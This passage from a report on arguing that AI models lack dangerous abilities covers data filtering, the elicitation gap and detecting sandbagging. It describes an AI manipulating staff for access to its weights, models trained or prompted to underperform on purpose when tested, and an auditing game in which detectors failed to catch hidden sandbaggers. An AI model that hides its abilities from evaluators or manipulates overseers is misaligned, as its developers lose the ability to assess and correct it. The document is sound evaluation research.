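Similar representations also don't guarantee similar abilities. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that every language model they examined represented numbers with repeating patterns of periods 2, 5 and 10. The same patterns appear in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. Fu and colleagues then trained several types of network on the same data and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 with a transformer, the usual design for language models. With an LSTM, an older design, it stayed at chance, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger.

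The evidence for convergence therefore gives some support to projecting results from one model to another of the same design on a simple task, particularly if it concerns what the mechanisms do and not just how they look. It gives less support for projecting results on cyberattacks, where models can differ in strategy as well as in mechanism. For example, two models with identical circuits for reading code could attack in different ways if only one was trained on text about a particular flaw.

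### Arguing from a missing component

Some developers may prefer to show that a model lacks a skill the harm requires, without testing the harm itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. Its example is an AI system inside a company that tries to manipulate employees, perhaps into giving it access to its own weights. A direct argument would show that the model fails when it attempts such manipulation in realistic tests, while an indirect one would show that it lacks one of three required skills: awareness of its situation, strategic planning, or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want).

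The direct argument can be very expensive, while a benchmark of planning puzzles is far cheaper. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest aiming for 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task, and say that realistic tests need human participants. Even if every attempt failed, meeting that standard would take about 4,600 independent attempts per task, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01.

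Dassanayake and colleagues nevertheless recommend direct arguments wherever possible. An indirect argument needs the further assumption that the list of components covers every way the model might succeed. They add that strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people very well but plans poorly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

Because of this second problem, a separate pass mark for each component can give the wrong answer. Suppose manipulation succeeds whenever a model's scores for planning and theory of mind add up to at least 10, and the developer treats a score below 5 on either as proof of inability. A model with 3 for planning and 8 for theory of mind would count as unable, although its total is 11. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds to allow for this. In the example, the developer would have to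 know how far a very high score on one component can compensate for a low score on the other, which a benchmark for a single component can't establish.

The missing component can also come from outside the model. Software that keeps a written plan and reminds the model of the next step may make up for poor planning, and in cases of misuse the attacker can do the planning. An indirect argument is strongest when the task can't be done without the component and nobody can easily supply it.

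### A model that never learned the material

In the most careful attempt to build in such a gap, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) removed text about biological weapons before training so that the model would never learn about them. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on potentially dangerous biology. The stricter version of their filter dropped every training document that contained two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a second program in the final stage to restore harmless documents that the list had flagged. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and compared them with one trained on all the data.

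O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test, a public multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

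The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Earlier safeguards, added after a model has learned the material, typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden, because a model that already has an ability usually needs little training to show it.

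O'Brien and colleagues don't think this is enough to stop a determined attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the exam and the documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering made much less difference when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and supplied text.

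Filtering stopped the model from recalling the information, but the model could still read it in documents. An exam without reference material tests only recall, so failing it supports the claim that the model can't provide the information from memory, but not the claim that it can't help someone who has the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could have found it without the model. That limits the harm from looking facts up, but it is less reassuring if the model can also explain a paper the user could not have understood, combine several papers, or correct the user's mistakes.

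A larger model might also work out the missing facts from the general biology that the filter left in. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are poor evidence about this, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. They also doubt that filtering prevents behavior that doesn't depend on precise facts. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Filtering is therefore better suited to hazards that require specific, uncommon knowledge than to manipulation, for which a model can draw on almost anything people have written.

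Despite these limits, a developer that filters its data knows which material the model never saw and can state the inability claim accordingly.

### Can testers look inside the model?

If failed tests don't show which ways of doing a task remain, testers could look for the mechanisms directly. De Varda and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is an encouraging example. For each of the 13 models, they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to solving problems written in numerals, then measured how strongly those units contributed when the problems were written in words.

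The English problems shared the most units with the numeral problems, and the models did best on them. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish, though the trend in Italian could have been chance. A model almost always got a given verbal problem wrong when it made little use of its numeral circuit. Strong use of the circuit meant the model was more likely to be right, but it still often failed. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

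An inability argument has to predict failure, but the reason for the failure matters. If a model fails in Italian because it isn't using its numeral circuit, it still has that circuit, and translating the prompt may be enough for it to succeed. If the model uses the circuit and fails anyway, the failure is better evidence of a real limit. Both failures count as wrong answers in a test score, so mechanistic evidence could help testers separate failures that a different prompt might fix from those that it probably wouldn't.

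Testers would have trouble applying the method to a hazardous task. De Varda and colleagues first need a version of the task that the model does well, and they found that circuits located on problems the model couldn't solve had no predictive value. If a model fails every version of an attack, testers have no working circuit to start from. They could use easier exercises, but would then have to assume that the hard attack needs the same circuit. A simpler measure, how uncertain the model was about its next word, predicted correct answers about as well as the method did in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

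Finding one circuit for a task doesn't show that it is the only one. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the standard method returned a single circuit that worked well for both, even though the circuit for addition was useless for boxes. Researchers could not have detected the mixture from the circuit's score. The result also depends on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two ways of finding the components responsible for a task and found an average overlap of only 0.23 out of 1. One of the methods gave more similar circuits for two different tasks, with an overlap of 0.56. With tools like these, researchers can sometimes show that a mechanism is present, but they are far from being able to show that no other mechanism could do the same task.

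### Predicting failure from a profile of abilities

Testers can also try to predict how a model will do on tasks they haven't given it. The best-known method is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It rates each question's demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. A predictor then compares the model's profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a new question.

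Zhou and colleagues rated questions from 20 benchmarks and predicted success on individual questions with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. They also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than predictors that learned directly from the question text. The accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a model succeeds, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, predicting success every time would be 80% accurate. The result on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to safety, since a developer wants to project from harmless questions to a task that nobody can safely test.

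For an inability argument, a profile improves on a single pass mark. A predictor can learn from the data how far strength on one scale makes up for weakness on another, which was the problem with the planning and theory of mind scores. But the ratings still depend on how raters assume the task would be done. If they think an attack requires a new exploit, they will rate it high on reasoning, and the profile will underestimate a model that has memorized an old exploit that works.

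Treating the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time as the limit of its ability also understates the risk on a hazardous task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at level 3, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 9 with each further level. It will succeed 10% of the time at level 4 and about 1.2% at level 5. A predictor that gives only the likelier outcome would predict failure at level 5 and be right nearly every time, yet an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

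Testers can check a profile's predictions on harmless tasks, which they can't do with a claim about routes that nobody has listed. If a model keeps succeeding where its profile predicts failure, it may be using a route that the ratings don't capture. Testers can then read the transcripts to find out how it succeeded and write a test for that route.

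## How much ability do evaluators fail to bring out?

Even when a test covers the right route, a capable model may fail it because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded prompt. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone could get it to do. The Elicitation premise of an inability argument assumes this gap is small enough to ignore, so that a model able to do the proxy tasks would have passed at least one of the tests. This premise can be false even if nobody is hiding anything.

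Refusals are the most visible source of the gap. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20% after further training, which removed the refusals and also made it better at biology. A tester who counted the refusals as failures would have badly underestimated the model.

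In the running example, the developer tried three prompts and two sets of hacking tools. The model might have solved some of the hard exercises with a better debugger, software that let it keep notes, more time to reason, or a hundred attempts instead of six. Someone might also fine-tune it on similar exercises, or write better software for it a month after release. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate how small shortfalls add up. If nine such choices each bring out 90% of what they could, and their effects multiply, the test shows only 39% of the model's ability:

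0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

In practice, evaluators' choices are not independent, since a large computing budget can partly make up for clumsy software. Evaluators therefore have to measure the size of the gap by experiment.

### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the computing power used in the original training would have to increase to improve performance as much. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain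 on those tests was more than 20.

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people who can't afford to train a frontier model could therefore afford to improve one. But the gains were often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic. The survey also relied on other people's experiments.

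METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. The raw version succeeded 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much to a model that has already been competently fine-tuned, though it expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Performance had also leveled off by 500,000 tokens per task, so there was little sign that longer runs would help.

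### Larger computing budgets

Longer runs became useful for cyber tasks around November 2025. Earlier models tended to lose track of the task or fail to recover from mistakes, so a longer run mostly just cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

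AISI later expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and developers often cite models' failure on these tasks as evidence of inability. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

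The relationship is only a rough trend, and better models may need fewer tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a simpler set on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens. Each task was estimated to take eight hours or more.

In a separate study of two simulated attacks, AISI found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker doesn't need special skill to buy more tokens.

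It is less clear how far this applies outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks. In practice, the models could submit unlimited answers, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
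|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Letting models answer repeatedly added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told them whether each answer was right,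 and 9 when they didn't.

A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, but someone growing a virus may wait weeks to learn that a step went wrong. Larger budgets will therefore probably bring out more extra ability in hacking than in laboratory advice. The "any answer" rule also overstates a model's ability on tasks without feedback, because a user who receives five different answers may not know which to follow. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

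A model can run out of tokens on a task that it would also have failed with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that used up its budget on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. With much larger budgets, it solved almost no more of them. On the same exercises, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models gained little after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new ones after 800. Testers can't tell whether a larger budget would help a particular model until they try one.

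### Better agent software

Estimates of how much scaffolding matters vary widely. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffold designs on questions that require web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best design than with the worst, while GPT-5.5 scored only 6 points higher. Starace had wrongly predicted that more capable models would depend less on the design. The 28-point gap is a generous estimate because it excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest design also had different web tools from the other two, which may account for some of the gap.

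Other comparisons found smaller effects. METR (2026) checked whether its own general-purpose scaffolding was limiting models' performance by comparing it with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple design in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat its more complicated one in 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of at most 8 points in how many tasks a model solved, but up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that switching to software designed for a particular benchmark sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, although software that helped some models made others worse.

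These findings are easier to reconcile if scaffolding often affects how many tokens a model needs to solve a task more than whether it can solve it at all. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for an exercise with one scaffold design and 40 million with another. It passes with either design if its budget is 50 million tokens. If the budget is 10 million, it fails with the second, and the failure looks like inability. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several designs and taking the best result when the aim is to measure a model's maximum ability.

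### Can fine-tuning find a hidden ability?

If a model fails with every prompt and tool they try, testers can fine-tune it and see whether it starts to succeed. To learn how well this works, they need models known to have an ability they don't show. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew what each model could do, they could measure how much of that ability their methods missed.

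In programming and mathematics, training on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer. Training on one subject also recovered performance on others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password. Models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data as models that had it added later, but this was still a small amount.

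Recovery was much less complete when the examples were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, and many of those answers were wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their real ability, however many examples they were trained on. Anthropic had used a similar method in 2024 to test Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from that test.

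They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the performance on programming. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never solved a problem, which left few correct answers to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

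So fine-tuning is most reliable where someone can already show the model how to do the task, which fits Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about using it to elicit superhuman abilities. The experiments may also be too easy, because a password is a simple rule and a real model's ability might depend on its circumstances in more complicated ways. When the password was present, most of the locked models learned to imitate a model that Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained for the task. This may have made the hidden ability easier to bring out than it would be in an ordinary model.

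### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used fine-tuning on a much larger scale before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, so tests of the released version alone are weak evidence about misuse. Wallace and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, a good training system and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

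The biology version improved a great deal, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to use a web browser better. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's tests and scored lower than o3 on all the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3.

After training on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, the hacking version scored slightly higher on professional-level ones, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried three other methods, including having the model choose among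 several possible next steps, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that, even with this training, the model did not reach the High threshold in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

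This is much better evidence than a failed test of the released model, because OpenAI did what a well-funded attacker would do and probably did it more competently. But part of the argument is that the fine-tuned model is mostly no better than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. If OpenAI's testers had failed to bring out o3's full ability, they would have underestimated gpt-oss too. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their agent software was basic. They could not test improvements that nobody had invented yet, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone finds one.

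### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability all along or have just learned it. The amount of training helps distinguish the two. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long retraining, which suggests they lacked the ability. The password-locked models must already have had the ability to program, because training on one solved problem can't teach it. The amount of training OpenAI used falls somewhere between these two cases.

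Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. They admit that this definition leaves out abilities that someone with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.

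A developer arguing for inability can often leave open whether training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. If a model still fails after competent training on the task, it probably couldn't do the task before the training, so the failure is evidence of inability either way. The distinction matters more when the model succeeds. If the weights are public, an attacker can repeat the training, and an ability that inexpensive training can add is as dangerous as one the model already had. If the company guards the weights and doesn't let customers fine-tune, the same success may greatly overstate what a user could get from the model. The developer then has to consider who could repeat the training, including whether someone could steal the weights to do it.

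### Matching the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, testers only have to elicit more ability from a model than the attackers they are worried about could. The EU's code of practice similarly requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

Matching even a modest attacker takes more effort than it may seem. The cyber template of Goemans and colleagues includes a technical non-expert with up to $1,000 to spend. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so this person could afford around 100 of them. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs, independently of one another. Five test runs will all fail 77% of the time, but an attacker with 100 runs will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time:

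0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

A large developer can afford to match this. At $10 a run, 100 runs of each of the 71 hacking exercises in AISI's collection would cost about $71,000. Matching future attackers is harder, because $1,000 will buy more runs as tokens get cheaper, and people will keep improving the software around the model. An effort that matches today's attackers therefore supports a claim only about today, and the developer needs something else to cover the rest of the time the model is in use.

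### Adding a margin

A margin of safety is meant to account for this. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which a developer introduces protective measures at a lower capability level than the one it considers hazardous. METR recommended a margin for the same reason, since the developer or someone who steals the weights might improve the model after the tests.

AISI's figures suggest that the developer should set the margin as a ratio rather than a fixed amount. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The first increase is a little over 3 hours and the second is 12, but the ratios are similar, about 6 and 7. If a developer considers a model dangerous once it can reliably carry out attacks that take an expert 20 hours, and tests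 it with 2.5 million tokens, dividing 20 hours by 7 gives an alert level of slightly under 3 hours. If better scaffolding and fine-tuning might double the horizon again, the alert level drops to about an hour and a half.

This calculation assumes that the next model's gap will be no wider than the last one's. There is some reason to doubt this, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing, and Starace found no general tendency for the effect of scaffolding to shrink as models improve. A margin based on older models may therefore be too narrow for newer ones, where it matters most. A margin also only helps a developer whose model is well below the threshold. Mythos Preview, which solved eight-hour tasks with a small budget, would be far over the alert level in this example, so its developer would need some other argument for safety.

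Testers can also plot the score against the token budget and check whether it is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understated the models' ability. A flat curve is more reassuring, but less so if it is flat at zero. For The Last Ones, a graph of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens. AISI also records how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes, which can show progress long before the model completes the whole attack.

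### How developers justify their elicitation

Anyone relying on a negative result needs to know how hard the testers tried, and published research often doesn't report this. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time, and the gap was growing. Only 21% of the papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. Their results are a reason to check what the researchers tested before citing an academic finding that "AI cannot do X" in a safety case.

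Developers' policies are vague on related points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for analyzing and evaluating risk was 17%. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a definition it is hard to say how wide a safety margin should be. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better in practice than its policy promises.

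The Future of Life Institute reviewed what eight companies reported about the tests they ran. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some of their methods, such as tools, repeated attempts and versions of the model that don't refuse. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Even OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which tests used custom training, scaffolding or special prompts. A list of methods also doesn't show that the testers used them well enough. To show that, a developer would have to publish how the scores changed as the testers tried harder, and whether the scores had stopped rising when the testing ended.

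## What if the model underperforms on purpose?

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which a model may choose or which someone may train into it. More tokens, better tools and clearer prompts raise the score of a model that is trying to do the task, but they may not help if the model holds back whenever it recognizes a test.

Most testing errors are unrelated to the model being tested. A clumsy tool, for example, hampers a model more on some exercises than on others and would hamper a user too, so testers can make progress by trying other tools and exercises. But a model that sandbags fails because it is being tested, so it will also fail every further test it recognizes.

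Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are capable, and that each test detects 80% of the capable models that try. If all of them try, ten failed tests leave almost no doubt. But if 5 of the 20 fail on purpose every time, they will still be there among the 80 incapable models after any number of tests:

5 / (5 + 80) ≈ 5.9%.

A software fault shared by every test has a similar effect. Having a skilled person attempt the exercises can expose such a fault, but it doesn't help against sandbagging, because the person would pass and the model would still fail.

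### A model with a switch

The model in the running example could have two parts, one excellent at hacking and one poor, with a switch that sends the forty exercises to the poor part and everything else to the excellent one. It would fail the ten hardest exercises just as an incapable model would, and a tester who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell the difference. New exercises would expose this switch, but they wouldn't expose one that responded to something all such exercises share, such as a flag to retrieve.

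Frontier models almost certainly don't contain a switch this crude, but we believe this because of what we know about how developers make them, not because of their scores on hacking exercises. To conclude from failed tests that a model is incapable, a developer has to assume that it uses its abilities as fully on test inputs as it will on the inputs it gets in use. More tests of the same sort can't support this assumption. If the model does equally badly on two sets of exercises, the developer learns that results carry over from one test to another, but not whether they carry over to real attacks.

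Goodman's "grue" has the same structure, but the comparison makes sandbagging look more far-fetched and harder to investigate than it is. The emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue", and the failed exercises fit both "the model fails at every attack" and "the model fails at attacks in tests and succeeds at others", so neither set of observations alone can settle which hypothesis is true. Nothing in an emerald responds to when someone first observes it, whereas a language model's output depends on its input. Tests often look different from real work, so a model could respond to them differently. No observation made before 2050 could show whether emeralds are green or grue, but testers can disguise a test, retrain the model or examine its internal states today.

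### Chosen, trained in, or accidental

The usual definition of sandbagging, strategic underperformance on an evaluation, comes from van der Weij and colleagues (2024). They showed that models could be prompted or fine-tuned to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, according to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). Their work showed that selective failure is possible, but not that a model would do it without being prompted or trained to.

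A developer has a motive to train a model to sandbag, since a model that scores above a threshold costs more to release. Balesni and colleagues mention this incentive. Researchers routinely train models to sandbag so that they can test detection methods, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models, and this is strong evidence that such training can work. None of this is evidence that a company has trained a model to sandbag to get it past the company's own tests.

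Training can also hide an ability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this might happen when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only suppresses it. It might also happen when a developer trains a model to stop refusing, so that testers can measure its ability, and the model stops refusing openly but still gives poor answers. The evidence is mostly indirect. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking easy to undo, so a test made just after it would have understated what the model could do. This isn't sandbagging in the strict sense, because nobody intended it. It also need not happen only in tests, since ordinary users may get the same poor answers until someone retrains the model.

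Evidence that models choose to sandbag comes from experiments that give them a reason to. AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted but had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the law firm CMS. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) says earlier work had found models that underperformed without explicit instructions, though only in controlled settings. The two findings are compatible if "spontaneously" means outside a scenario that researchers designed to encourage sandbagging.

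An October 2026 experiment shows that whether a model sandbags can depend heavily on what it believes about the test. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that they had prompted to play a model with a hidden goal. It never sandbagged when given the questions alone. They then added a note saying that the questions stood in for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. With the note, it sandbagged on 43% of questions. Its written reasoning showed that it doubted the note about half the time. It nearly always answered honestly when it doubted the note and nearly always sandbagged when it believed it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents that made the note more credible, sandbagging rose to 96%.

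The prompt supplied the motive in this experiment. Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that would hide misbehavior from their overseers without such a prompt. They tried 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios that were obviously tests, and none did so reliably. Some declined to misbehave out of honesty, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that someone was testing them. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but the scenarios did not concern capability tests, and the 13 did not include the strongest closed models.

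### AISI's auditing game

Nobody knows which models are natural sandbaggers, so it is hard to measure how well a detection method works on them. AISI, with colleagues from the research organization FAR.AI and from Anthropic, therefore staged a contest in which one side knew which models were sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they sandbagged. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model known to be honest.

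In a trial game with simple models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. The red team then made the task harder. It password-locked two copies of the larger Llama-3.3-70B, named Cedar and Oak, so that they imitated the small honest model unless the input contained a hidden signal. It also gave two of the three honest models odd habits to attract suspicion.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, before training it | After the training phase |
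|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a copy of the small reference model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. It judged only Oak correctly and reported that Cedar was the one model fit to deploy. It then had another 80 hours, with training allowed. This time it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, so it still did worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its percentages, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

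Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a truly weak model. The AI agents that helped with the reading were also too suspicious. One of them treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that the model was aiming for 50%. The blue team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they expected more from a model that looked so large. Yew was the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing.

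Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The blue team expected the right prompt to help sandbaggers more than honest models, but Cedar improved less than Yew. Even irrelevant prompts raised some honest models' scores.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, did better. The blue team trained its probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. They correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them in Baobab, and they didn't work on Oak. The blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights of the two sandbaggers, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. The best score with noise was on average 9% above the normal score on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 4% above it on tasks where they performed well. The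 gap was too small and inconsistent to be a dependable sign of sandbagging.

Fine-tuning a model on a single correct solution to a test task, taken from a stronger model, worked best. It lifted Cedar above the level it reached with its hidden signal. The blue team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on a solution to a hacking exercise, but when Taylor and colleagues tried this afterward, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the lost performance.

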